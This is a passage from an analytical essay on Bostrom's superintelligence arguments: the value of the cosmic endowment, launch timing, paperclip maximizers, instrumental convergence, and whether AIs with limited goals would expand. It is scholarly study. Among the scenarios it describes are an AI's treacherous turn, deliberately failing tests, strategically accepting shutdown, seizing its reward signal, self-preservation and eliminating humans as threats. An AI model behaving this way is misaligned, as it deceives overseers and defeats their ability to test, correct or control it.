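The objection is strong against Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing, but much weaker against his trade of 10 million years' delay for one percentage point of that chance. Ord puts the existential risk by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then. If those figures are even roughly right, governments acting together would be dealing with probabilities of ordinary size, though an individual donor usually would not.

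### When only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so leaving the galaxies empty does not count as a loss. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom estimates that, on this view, sudden extinction would mean each of the six billion people alive lost about 40 years of life. He compares this to the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, and says preventing extinction would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

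This view has an odd consequence for future generations. Almost any large-scale action changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, and therefore which people are born. If we leave behind a damaged world, the people living in it would not otherwise have existed, so we have not made them worse off as long as their lives are worth living. Many people find this hard to accept, and it is one of the main reasons for preferring an impersonal standard.

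The stars become relevant again if people alive today might live to use them. Bostrom argued that it would be unwise to give this a probability below 1%, given how badly people predict technology. He conceded that more money does little for the well-being of someone as rich as Bill Gates, but thought that much longer lives and greater mental powers might not lose their value in the same way. If so, existing people could have an astronomical amount to gain, but only if they are still alive when the technology arrives, so they would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, also reports that the person-affecting view favours speed.

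In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom applies this standard to AI with much more modest assumptions. People now have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

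This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Waiting is often better, because researchers can use the time to make the AI safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is:

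t = (1/s) × ln[p × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and s is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the best wait is about nine years.

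The answer to the 20% case is very different under the cosmic standard. With a billion-year future at stake, waiting is worthwhile until another year of safety work reduces the risk by less than about one in a billion, which takes about 160 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) balances the danger of launching too early against other existential risks that people can face while they wait. If those other risks add up to 0.1% a year and end once the AI is safely running, the best wait falls to about 29 years.

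| Who counts | Other existential risk while waiting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | None beyond the ordinary death rate | About 8 months |
| All possible people | None | About 160 years |
| All possible people | 0.1% a year | About 29 years |

Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

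Counting expected years of life leaves out much of what people care about. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin toss that would either double our remaining lifespan or kill us immediately. When he allows for this kind of caution, the best times to launch come later, but not by enough to overturn his general result. He also points out that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young, though a grandparent may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake.

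Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. In an online discussion, one reader expected people to quote the paper's surgery comparison as though it settled the matter, despite the paper's disclaimers about policy. The reply, apparently from Bostrom, suggests treating the person-affecting view as one "caucus" in a moral parliament, where several ethical views have a say and none decides everything alone. The same limit would apply to the cosmic standard.

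## How does a paperclip goal lead to the conversion of galaxies?

Bostrom's moral argument covers only why it would matter if humanity lost the cosmic endowment. To explain how an AI with the goal of making paperclips would use the endowment up, he combined two ideas in 2012 that he had first written about separately: a superintelligence with a pointless goal, and a sphere of technology that spreads outwards from Earth. In 2014 he used them to argue that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of building a superintelligence.

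### The paperclips and the sphere

Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He first uses them only to show how arbitrary a goal could be, imagining a superintelligence that wants "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, he considers what might follow from a programming mistake and describes an AI that fills space with paperclip factories.

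Bostrom barely explains why this AI would leave Earth. He lists von Neumann probes among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly. He also suggests that the first superintelligence might have no rivals, because it could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. The 2003 version assumes a goal with no limit on quantity, so an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible could always use another planet. Despite the example, Bostrom concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

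*Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry that credits the 2003 paper with first describing the maximizer, gives two reasons for choosing paperclips. Nobody is likely to build an AI to maximize them, and they don't stir emotions the way curing cancer or winning a war would.

The factory appears in a later version of the story. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes an AI designed to manage production, whose final goal is to maximize the manufacture of paperclips. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile of Bostrom, merges the two versions by starting with a system told to improve a factory's output and continuing in the words of the 2003 paper. The factory matters because its owner presumably wants about as many paperclips as customers will buy, so the AI's unlimited goal misstates a limited wish.

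The sphere comes from a more hopeful work, Bostrom's 2009 chapter *The Future of Humanity*, which considers what might become of us if we avoid existential disasters. Machine intelligence and nanotechnology could make it affordable to send out probes that land on a planet, build a manufacturing base and launch more probes. Over time, the resources of the entire accessible universe might become some kind of infrastructure, perhaps "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. From the outside, this would look like a sphere growing evenly in all directions from Earth. Bostrom credits the picture to the roboticist Hans Moravec.

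Expansion across galaxies can happen without anything going wrong. A flourishing civilization and a paperclip maximizer might look much the same from another galaxy. The kinds of lives inside the expanding sphere, if any, depend on how the expansion begins and develops.

Bostrom also suggests that the expansion could start as a race. No participant would have to want the whole universe, because each would have a reason to claim territory before the others did. In the 2012 paper, a single agent with no rivals expands over the same sphere to serve whatever final goal it has.

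### Why unrelated goals need the same things

Bostrom builds on Stephen Omohundro's work to link an arbitrary goal to predictable expansion. In two papers from 2008, Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom calls these papers pioneering but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though most people file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

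Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things are worth having in many different circumstances, whether an agent wants paperclips or digits of pi, because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five of these things and gives exceptions to each.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not apply |
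|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its final goal | A copy or successor will do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goals | The agent's future self will pursue what it wants now | Others will only cooperate if the agent changes its goals |
| Becoming more intelligent | The agent makes better decisions | It can rely on expert advice, or thinking costs too much |
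| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent wants | Developing the technology costs more than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | The agent cannot use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

Drawbacks can outweigh these reasons. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

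The thesis also answers a common complaint about stories of AI takeover. *Superintelligence 12*, another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker asks why an intelligent machine would want to depose its masters. Bostrom's AI seeks matter because paperclips are made of it. It has no desire to dominate, and it would have the same reason to seek matter if it were perfectly meek. Other critics accept that power is useful but doubt that this gives an AI enough reason to seize it.

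Some of Bostrom's reasons assume that the agent's goals have a certain scope. He introduces self-preservation by supposing that the agent's goal "extends some way into the future". An agent whose goal extends only ten minutes has this reason to survive for only ten minutes. In the passage on intelligence, he says that a rational agent would place a very high value on improving itself, at least in the special case where it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and its final goals are "fairly unbounded". Such an agent could gain control of the accessible universe by becoming cleverer, and would have a use for all of it. Bostrom's strongest claim about self-improvement therefore applies to agents with very wide goals, and he repeats the qualification in the 2014 book.

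### From one probe to a sphere

Bostrom argues that a paperclip AI that already controlled the Earth could still have uses for more resources. With mature technology, it could turn basic matter and energy into almost anything it valued. It could also use them to think faster, keep backups or build defences, and such projects could easily consume more than one planet. People often accumulate far more than they need because they want status, friends or mates, but Bostrom rejects the inference that an AI with nobody to impress would settle for enough hardware to run itself.

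To spread across galaxies, the AI only has to build and launch one probe that works, because the probe and its descendants can copy themselves using local material. If the number of probes doubled in every round of copying, 68 rounds would produce more than one for each of the 2 × 10^20 stars that Bostrom thinks fast probes could reach. He concludes that expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources had only marginal value.

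To a paperclip maximizer, their value is far from marginal. The reachable stars contain enough mass for about 2 × 10^53 one-gram paperclips, and the Solar System contains enough for about 2 × 10^33. Imagine that launching a single probe would somehow use up the entire Solar System, and that the probe would succeed with probability p. The AI should still launch it if:

p × 2 × 10^53 > 2 × 10^33

That is true for any probability above 10^-20. The result depends on all three dimensions of goal scope. The AI has to value the last paperclip as much as the first, a paperclip in a distant galaxy as much as one on Earth, and a paperclip in five billion years as much as one today. Bostrom includes all three conditions in the goal when he writes that the AI wants to maximize paperclips "in its future lightcone".

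If the probes spread outward in all directions at a constant speed, the volume of the AI's territory grows eightfold each time their travel time doubles. The supply of resources grows less smoothly because matter is clumped. Bostrom describes spurts as the probes reach nearby stars, a steadier period while they fill the disc of the Milky Way, and then more spurts when they arrive at neighbouring galaxies. Over billions of years, the expansion of space carries the remaining galaxies out of reach, and the growth stops.

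Bostrom attaches four main conditions to this prediction:

- The AI is a singleton, with no significant rival or opposition.
- Its technology is mature enough to reach distant resources and turn them into something useful.
- No other civilization has already taken those resources.
- Acquiring more of them is cheap.

If the conditions fail, expansion may not be worthwhile. An agent with poor technology may do better to use its resources directly on its goal, and one that starts late may find nothing left to claim. Bostrom admits that we do not fully understand the strategic questions facing an AI that isn't sure whether it has rivals. For example, such an AI might suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and its plans would then depend on what sort of simulation it thought it was in.

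Even a singleton might decide against developing a technology. Bostrom's possible reasons include a very high discount rate, a final goal that forbids the technology, and a binding promise not to develop it. Another is fear of instability, as when a world government avoids inventions that would make rebellion easier. Self-copying probes could raise the same fear, since distant copies whose goals had changed would become rivals to an AI that previously had none.

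None of the four conditions limits the scope of the AI's goal. Bostrom leaves scope out deliberately, because he believes that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would expand. But whether the resources and risk involved in expansion count as small depends on how much the AI gains from it. For an AI that wants paperclips throughout its future light cone, almost any sacrifice would be small by comparison, whereas an AI with a modest goal could gain so little from another galaxy that even a slight effort or risk would outweigh the benefit.

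### Why Bostrom thinks doom is the default

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether doom is the default outcome. He starts by arguing that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to form a singleton and shape the future on its own. What happens next depends on its goals, and the orthogonality thesis implies that nobody can simply assume they will be benevolent. Unless its developers make a special effort, it may have some simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. In many situations, an AI with that goal would have instrumental reasons to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats.

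Humans might threaten such an AI. They are also made of useful atoms, and they need local resources that the AI could use for other things. Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily become extinct, and quickly.

Bostrom words the argument cautiously. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and "would likely" have reasons to keep acquiring resources. If someone gave these three steps chances of 50%, 50% and 80%, each assuming the steps before it, the chance that all three hold would be 20%. That would still be alarming, but the phrase "default outcome" can suggest something closer to certainty.

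In the 2012 paper, Bostrom accepts that cooperating with humans could, in some circumstances, be an AI's best way to obtain more digits of pi. He worries about what the AI would do if the circumstances changed and it expected to calculate more digits by destroying us.

Human extinction requires much less than the conversion of galaxies. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Betz (2017) maps the premises and conclusions of the book's central argument. He describes the AI's power as the means to bring "any resources on earth, including humans, under its control". An AI with that much power could kill everyone without launching a probe. Counting the galaxies makes the loss larger, but the extinction argument does not depend on them.

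The argument does depend on the AI continuing to want more of the Earth, and the choice of examples makes this look easier to establish than it is. An AI calculating the digits of pi never runs out of digits, and a paperclip maximizer never has enough paperclips, so both goals lead directly to open-ended acquisition. Bostrom's other example is an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines. Because that count is finite, a further argument is needed to explain why the AI would not finish and stop.

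Bostrom expects readers to object that no sensible developer would release such a system without testing it. He replies that a dangerous AI would have a reason to pass the test. In what he calls a "treacherous turn", the AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it. It might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm. It might even accept being switched off if it expected the programmers to give its successor a similar goal.

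In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher observes that this reply has "significant epistemic costs". If safe and dangerous AIs were equally likely to behave well, we could learn nothing from good behaviour about which kind we had. Bostrom doesn't go quite that far. He notes that an AI's first realization that it ought to hide something would not be hidden, so developers might catch it at that moment. He also thinks tests are useful because bad behaviour is a clear warning, even though good behaviour doesn't guarantee safety.

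A treacherous turn also requires a goal that extends past the end of the test. An AI that cared only about the next hour would gain nothing by behaving well for a year.

### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom calls a failure "malignant" if it causes an existential catastrophe. Such a failure can happen only once, and only if developers have got nearly everything else right, because a weak AI could not do that much damage. One kind is infrastructure profusion, in which an agent "transforms large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure" to serve its goal and, as a side effect, prevents humanity from realizing its potential.

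Bostrom introduces the idea with an AI whose goal is to maximize a reward signal. Its designers expect it to earn the reward by doing useful work, but once it is powerful enough it can seize the mechanism and set the signal to its maximum. This is called wireheading, after experiments that stimulated the reward centres of the brain. Even with no other goal, a wireheaded AI could use extra resources to protect its signal from interruption, much as an addict takes steps to secure the next dose.

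Two other examples are better known. In one, which Bostrom credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI has to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics, is true. It turns the Solar System, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer, into computronium to work on the problem. In the other, the paperclip AI from the factory converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips.

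The answer to the Riemann hypothesis would be welcome, so all the harm comes from the equipment that the AI builds to find it. With paperclips, the harm comes partly from the factories and partly from the paperclips themselves. Bostrom classes the excess paperclips as "perverse instantiation", which means satisfying a goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. Danaher treats infrastructure profusion, the building of too much equipment, as one form of perverse instantiation. Bostrom's distinction is helpful when thinking about scope, because an AI makes too many paperclips only if its goal lets it benefit from more of them, but it might build too much equipment even in pursuit of a single answer.

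The examples also differ in scale. Bostrom's mathematical AI consumes the Solar System, and he doesn't say that it goes any further. Consuming the Solar System would kill everyone but leave almost the entire endowment untouched.

Bostrom comes closest to blaming the scope of the goals when he writes that such goals "would have been perfectly innocuous if they had been pursued as limited objectives". The word "pursued" is important because he argues that setting a limit in the goal, such as an exact number of paperclips, does not by itself limit the effort an AI will make to achieve it.

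### Would a superintelligence read its instructions sensibly?

The paperclip story seems to many people to describe a very stupid machine, since an AI clever enough to reach other galaxies should be able to work out that the factory's owner did not want the Earth and then space converted into factories. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* acknowledges that this may look "more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence".

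Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make us happy and that does so by implanting electrodes in our brains. A more efficient version of the AI copies our minds onto computers and replays one minute of digital ecstasy for ever. The AI may fully understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make us happy as their code defines happiness. It will care what they meant only if knowing this is useful, for instance by helping it pretend to share their intentions until it is too powerful to stop.

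This is a good reply if the programmers have already given the AI a faulty goal, but it doesn't show that they have to build AI that way. Danaher mentions Richard Loosemore's objection that the scenario assumes a particular style of AI design. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a reader proposes telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The reader argues that if the AI cannot correctly understand the instruction not to kill people, there is no reason to think it will understand "make 10 paperclips".

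In 2003, Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to help determine the real intention behind a request. If its final goal were to carry out that intention, it would have no reason to pretend. The remaining difficulty is giving it exactly that goal. Danaher quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a goal system that is 90% right may not deliver 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number will not reach somebody who is 90% similar to him.

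This dispute is about misalignment. If the critics are right, the factory AI will read its instructions sensibly and make only as many paperclips as its owner can sell. But a sensible reading limits the AI's goal only when the people giving the instructions want something limited. If its makers wanted as many happy lives as possible, even a perfectly obedient AI would have a reason to convert galaxies.

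Critics who object to the argument's scope grant that the AI may have the wrong goal but question how much of the universe it would need. *Superintelligence 12* points out that an agent with a short time horizon, or a goal that takes few resources to fulfil, should get less out of long-term investments in infrastructure than out of working directly on the task. Such an AI could completely misunderstand its instructions and still have little use for the resources of another star.

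## Would an AI with a limited goal expand too?

Bostrom thinks such an AI would probably take the other star anyway. Extra resources are nearly always of some use, and self-copying probes make them so easy to acquire that even a slight benefit can justify a launch. His 2012 paper applies this reasoning to goals with limits on space, time and quantity. In each case the benefit to the AI becomes very small, so whether it expands depends heavily on its other goals and on what could go wrong.

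### An AI that cares about one planet

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence caring only about what happens on its home planet could still have two uses for the rest of the universe. It could build computers elsewhere to work out better ways of using the planet's resources, and it could build ever stronger defences. He accepts that the benefit of extra resources might fall steeply, but he expects acquiring them to keep getting easier too, so the expansion might never stop.

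Computers become less useful the farther they are from Earth. One in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would need at least five million years to receive a question from Earth and return the answer. Computers would be useless in at least seven-eighths of the reachable volume, because neither answers nor cargo could ever reach Earth from there.

Defence is a better reason to expand far, since a threat could come from anywhere. But the AI would need defence most if other civilizations existed, and they would also make its expansion more likely to meet resistance. In an empty universe, the AI would mostly face local dangers, such as asteroids and the death of the Sun, which it might be able to handle with nearby resources. Still, it could never be certain that the universe was empty, so it would always have some reason to prepare for rivals.

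The benefit of further expansion could become very small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planet faces a 1% risk of destruction and that every tenfold increase in resources halves the risk. Going from one star to 2 × 10^20 stars takes about 20 such increases. The first lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and the last by about one in a hundred million. The AI should take the last step only if expanding that far creates less risk than it removes.

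Expansion could well create more rivals for the AI, since its distant probes might start competing with it. Launching them gives the AI more matter but less control, and it is hard to say whether that means more power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but adds that the claim may have little predictive value because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they provide.

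### Regions the AI does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, examine a similar question with a mathematical model. The universe consists of n separate regions, and s₁ to sₙ are their states. The agent gives each region a score and adds the scores up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions consume resources and others produce them. The agent follows the complete plan that leads to the highest final score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever state the region is in. An AI that cares about only one planet is indifferent to all the other regions.

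Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything the agent invests and at some point yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Suppose that a cheap lunch is available and does not interfere with the agent's other plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

- If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans extracts resources there.
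- If those resources would also let it achieve a higher score elsewhere, all its best plans extract resources there.
- If the agent cares about the region a little, all its best plans still do so, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of a region is worth 5 points to the agent. If the region's resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere from 100 to 110, the agent takes them. If they would raise it only to 103, the theorem does not apply, and the agent may leave the region alone.

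An agent has to take extra resources only if they improve its score. Otherwise, it may or may not take them. So how long an AI with a limited goal has to keep expanding depends on how long extra resources keep improving its score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of m symbols, each 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which releases one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, with more weight on some regions than others. If the agent is indifferent to one region, and the others start with at least m zeros in total, it burns all the symbols in that region except perhaps one.

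The result is different for the home-planet AI, which cares about only one region, whereas this agent cares about every region but one. The AI's home region contains at most m zeros, so it never needs more than m units of energy, which it can get by burning one untouched neighbouring region. Once no zeros are left at home, the AI could go on to burn the rest of the universe, but it would have no reason to, because that would not improve its score.

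The Bit Universe leaves out the two uses Bostrom has in mind, since it contains no threats to guard against and no better arrangements to discover. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume an agent that plans perfectly. They argue that a sufficiently powerful but imperfect agent would probably strip the same regions if it could work out how, but they admit their model cannot show when such an agent would start.

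Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results about agents indifferent to humanity plausible but unsurprising. He compares such an agent's attitude toward humanity to his own attitude toward the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The result about agents that do care about humanity interests him more. He accepts that almost any agent will sometimes have a good reason to move resources from one region to another, but he sees no proof that these transfers would become large enough to disempower humanity.

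Thorstad also points out that designers could give the human region a high weight. The agent would then bring resources into it from less favoured regions, which he says is "not obviously a bad thing". This is a good answer to the worry that the AI would strip the Earth, but not to Bostrom's argument about expansion. Bostrom expects the home-planet AI to bring in resources from elsewhere, and a high weight on Earth gives it more reason to do so.

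### An AI that discounts the future

Bostrom's argument about time concerns an AI that discounts the future at a constant rate. The weight it gives to future resources shrinks exponentially, while the speed of light stops its territory from growing faster than the cube of time. Exponential decline eventually outpaces cubic growth, so one might expect the AI to stop expanding at some point.

In a footnote, Bostrom replies that it would not. The discount rate reduces the present value of what a future probe will find, but it reduces the present cost of launching that probe as well. Suppose that the AI launches a probe T years from now at a cost of c. The journey takes d years and wins resources worth R. At a discount rate of r, the launch is worth this much today:

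e^(−rT) × (R × e^(−rd) − c)

The launch date affects only the first factor, which is always positive. So if a kind of trip is worth making now, it will still be worth making in 100 million years. Bostrom is right that the AI will never reach a date when it should give up.

Bostrom covers the length of the journey with the phrase "modulo a constant factor", but on long trips that factor is enormous. With a discount rate of 1% a year and travel at half the speed of light, a trip to the nearest star takes about 8.5 years and reduces the value of the prize by about 8%. A trip to Andromeda takes five million years and divides the value by about 10^21,700.

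An AI that discounts future paperclips by 1% a year could turn a one-tonne probe into a million one-gram paperclips now, or launch it. Even if the probe could turn everything within reach into 2 × 10^53 paperclips the moment it arrived, launching it would be the better choice only if it arrived within about 10,900 years. The AI might therefore spread from star to star throughout the Milky Way, but it would have no reason to cross to Andromeda unless stray stars between the galaxies let it travel in short steps.

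Distant resources also have almost no influence on what this AI does today. If its resources grow with the cube of the time t, in years, the discounted value of what it holds is proportional to:

t³ × e^(−0.01t)

This peaks at t = 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 years, when probes travelling at half the speed of light have gone 150 light years. About 99% of the total over all future time falls within the first thousand years. Lower discount rates move the peak outwards. The table leaves out the clumping of stars into galaxies and the expansion of space.

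| Yearly discount rate | When the discounted value peaks | Distance at half light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 years | 150 light years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 years | 15,000 light years |
| One in a million | 3 million years | 1.5 million light years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion years | 1.5 billion light years |

The cosmic endowment as a whole can motivate an AI only if its discount rate is close to zero. A paperclip maximizer with no discount rate would sacrifice the Solar System for a small chance of getting the rest of the endowment. With a discount rate of 1%, it would not give up one paperclip today to be certain of getting the rest in five million years.

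A fixed deadline limits expansion more strictly than a discount rate does. An AI that cares only about the next century has no use for anything more than 100 light years away, because nothing it sends could arrive in time. However, once the century is over, it has no reason to recall the probes it has already launched. If those probes can still copy themselves, the expansion could continue.

### Thirty-two paperclips

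An AI that wants 32 paperclips can make them from a few metres of wire. Bostrom argues that it might still keep acquiring resources without end, because it could never be completely sure it had succeeded. It could keep testing whether it had made 32 and whether they met the specifications. In his 2014 book he makes the same argument about an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips, adding that the AI could never entirely rule out having hallucinated them.

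Each round of tests would be less useful than the one before. Bostrom says the AI would continue "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility", and he assumes that the extra resources have no relevant downside. Summaries tend to omit these conditions. According to *Superintelligence 12*, for example, an AI that seems to have made its ten paperclips will always find it more valuable to become more certain than to stop.

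The conditions matter because the benefit of further checking is so small. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that the AI has reduced the probability it assigns to having failed to 10^-20. Ten tests are enough for this if each has an independent 1% chance of missing an error. Further checking can then add at most 10^-20 to the AI's expected utility, so almost any drawback is a reason to stop.

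| Drawback of further checking | Expected loss | Size relative to the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, which the AI dislikes very slightly | 10^-18 | 100 times |
| A one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking a paperclip | 10^-12 | 100 million times |
| A slight preference for leaving other planets alone | 10^-9 | 100 billion times |

Another problem for the argument is that tests are rarely independent. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI's memory is faulty, counting the paperclips ten more times with the same memory will not reduce that chance. Bostrom could reply that the AI would then want more computers to invent a different kind of test. But some doubts may be impossible to test, and Bostrom notes in another footnote that, in the usual formal models, information has no value if it will never affect a decision.

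Bostrom's argument holds in one case, where an AI's only goal is to have made 32 paperclips at some point. Effort and wrecked planets matter to such an AI only if they make success less likely. Damage done after the paperclips are made doesn't count, so there may be nothing to outweigh the tiny benefit of checking again that it succeeded. But if the paperclips have to stay intact, or the total has to be exactly 32, every new machine adds some risk of breaking one or making a 33rd.

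So the AI has to be extremely single-minded. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Some reply that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter to it. Gallow warns that this assumes something about what the AI wants, since a downside is something an agent does not want. His warning applies equally to critics who assume the AI would find endless checking a waste of time.

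### Adding a deadline

An AI sent on Gallow's milk errand seems to have no reason to gather resources before it delivers the milk, because that would only delay the delivery. Afterwards, it could still doubt whether it had really delivered the milk. It would have unlimited time to investigate, and the instruction gives it no reason to stop.

The ten-minute version works better. After the cut-off, the AI may still be unsure whether it succeeded, but finding out would not help it achieve the goal. The same is true of an order to make a million paperclips by midnight. A goal therefore needs a limit on time as well as on quantity to prevent endless checking.

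Even then, the AI could doubt whether the deadline had passed. An AI that cares only about its goal would have a tiny reason to keep working if it thought there was a 10^-20 chance that its clock was fast. A slight dislike of effort would be enough to stop it.

Repeated orders are harder to judge. An AI that has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year might want to recount this year's batch, but turning the Earth into counting machines could endanger next year's by causing a geological disaster or provoking people to resist. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing next year's batch is 10^14 times as large as a 10^-20 chance that this year's count is wrong. But because the order never expires, the AI always has a reason to protect its factory.

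It would not need other galaxies for raw material. Ten million one-gram paperclips a year weigh ten tonnes, and at that rate the mass of the Solar System would last for about 2 × 10^26 years. It would eventually need a replacement for the Sun, and it might want defences against rivals. Like the AI that cares about one planet for ever, it would gain much more from the early steps of expansion than from the later ones.

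### Goals that oppose expansion

Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis implies that an AI could also want to leave the universe alone. It might value untouched planets, try to use as few resources as possible, or refuse to act outside the Solar System. Developers could easily choose such a goal.

Gallow proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. So for infinitely many goals, staying at home is better than launching probes. He points out that this does not refute Bostrom, whose claim is about what is likely. But when Gallow assumes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, he finds no bias towards acquiring resources. He does find a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which gives some support to the idea of an AI that keeps checking its work.

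A goal that opposes expansion could still lead an AI to expand, depending on exactly what the goal is. An AI that wants to avoid disturbing other planets can stay where it is, but one that wants nobody to disturb them has a reason to send probes everywhere to keep intruders away. The second AI might expand as far as a paperclip maximizer would.

An AI might also have several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this makes extreme behaviour less likely, because agents are not always willing to pursue one goal at the expense of all the others. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In the same way, expanding might serve some of an AI's goals but harm others.

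But additional goals can have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI wants 32 paperclips above all, but also gives every further paperclip a billionth of the value of the first 32 together. If it could make 2 × 10^53 more, they would be worth 2 × 10^44 times as much as the first 32. Even one weak, open-ended preference can therefore make other galaxies worth taking, unless something limits how much value it can add.

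### Designing an AI that stops

Designers can try to limit how an AI chooses as well as its goals. One option is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. For example, an AI that only needs to be 95% sure it has made 32 paperclips can stop after one careful count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to a 1956 suggestion by the economist Herbert Simon.

But it could also convert the Earth into testing equipment, because that plan passes the threshold too. It might even build a second AI that maximizes, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call "a surefire way to satisfice". The threshold removes the AI's reason to expand but gives it no reason not to. Its behavior may then depend on which acceptable plan it finds first.

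Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* propose more explicit limits. One proposal would limit the AI's computing, energy and space, and have it aim for between 89% and 95% certainty instead of as much as possible. Another would limit the AI's energy use but not its intelligence. That limit would have to cover everything the AI controls, or it could hand the work to another machine.

Thorstad mentions two remedies from decision theory: putting an upper bound on the AI's utility and making the AI averse to risk. A bound would not stop the AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, because its utility is already capped at 1, the value of complete success. Risk aversion could make the checking worse. If the AI scores a probability p of success as p², which gives extra weight to possible failure, removing a small doubt becomes about twice as valuable. *Superintelligence 12* lists risk-averse preferences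 among those that do not encourage ambitious investments. That is plausible when investing is the riskier choice, but the checking AI would see stopping as riskier than continuing.

A penalty for side effects suits this AI better. If it loses even a tiny amount of utility for each change it makes to the world, a benefit of 10^-20 will almost never outweigh that loss. Thorstad suggests a related method, in which the AI estimates the probability that people would judge an action morally non-catastrophic, then multiplies the action's utility by that probability or by its square. If the probability is nearly 1 for stopping and one in a thousand for converting the Solar System into testing equipment, the checking AI has an overwhelming reason to stop.

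The same method fails with a paperclip maximizer. Squaring one in a thousand gives one in a million, but a millionth of 2 × 10^53 paperclips is still far more than any factory could make. Thorstad's other version, in which an AI ignores any action whose probability falls below some threshold, would work for both AIs. But it depends on an accurate estimate of that probability. People also might not consider it catastrophic to send probes to empty galaxies, at least until they wanted the galaxies for themselves.

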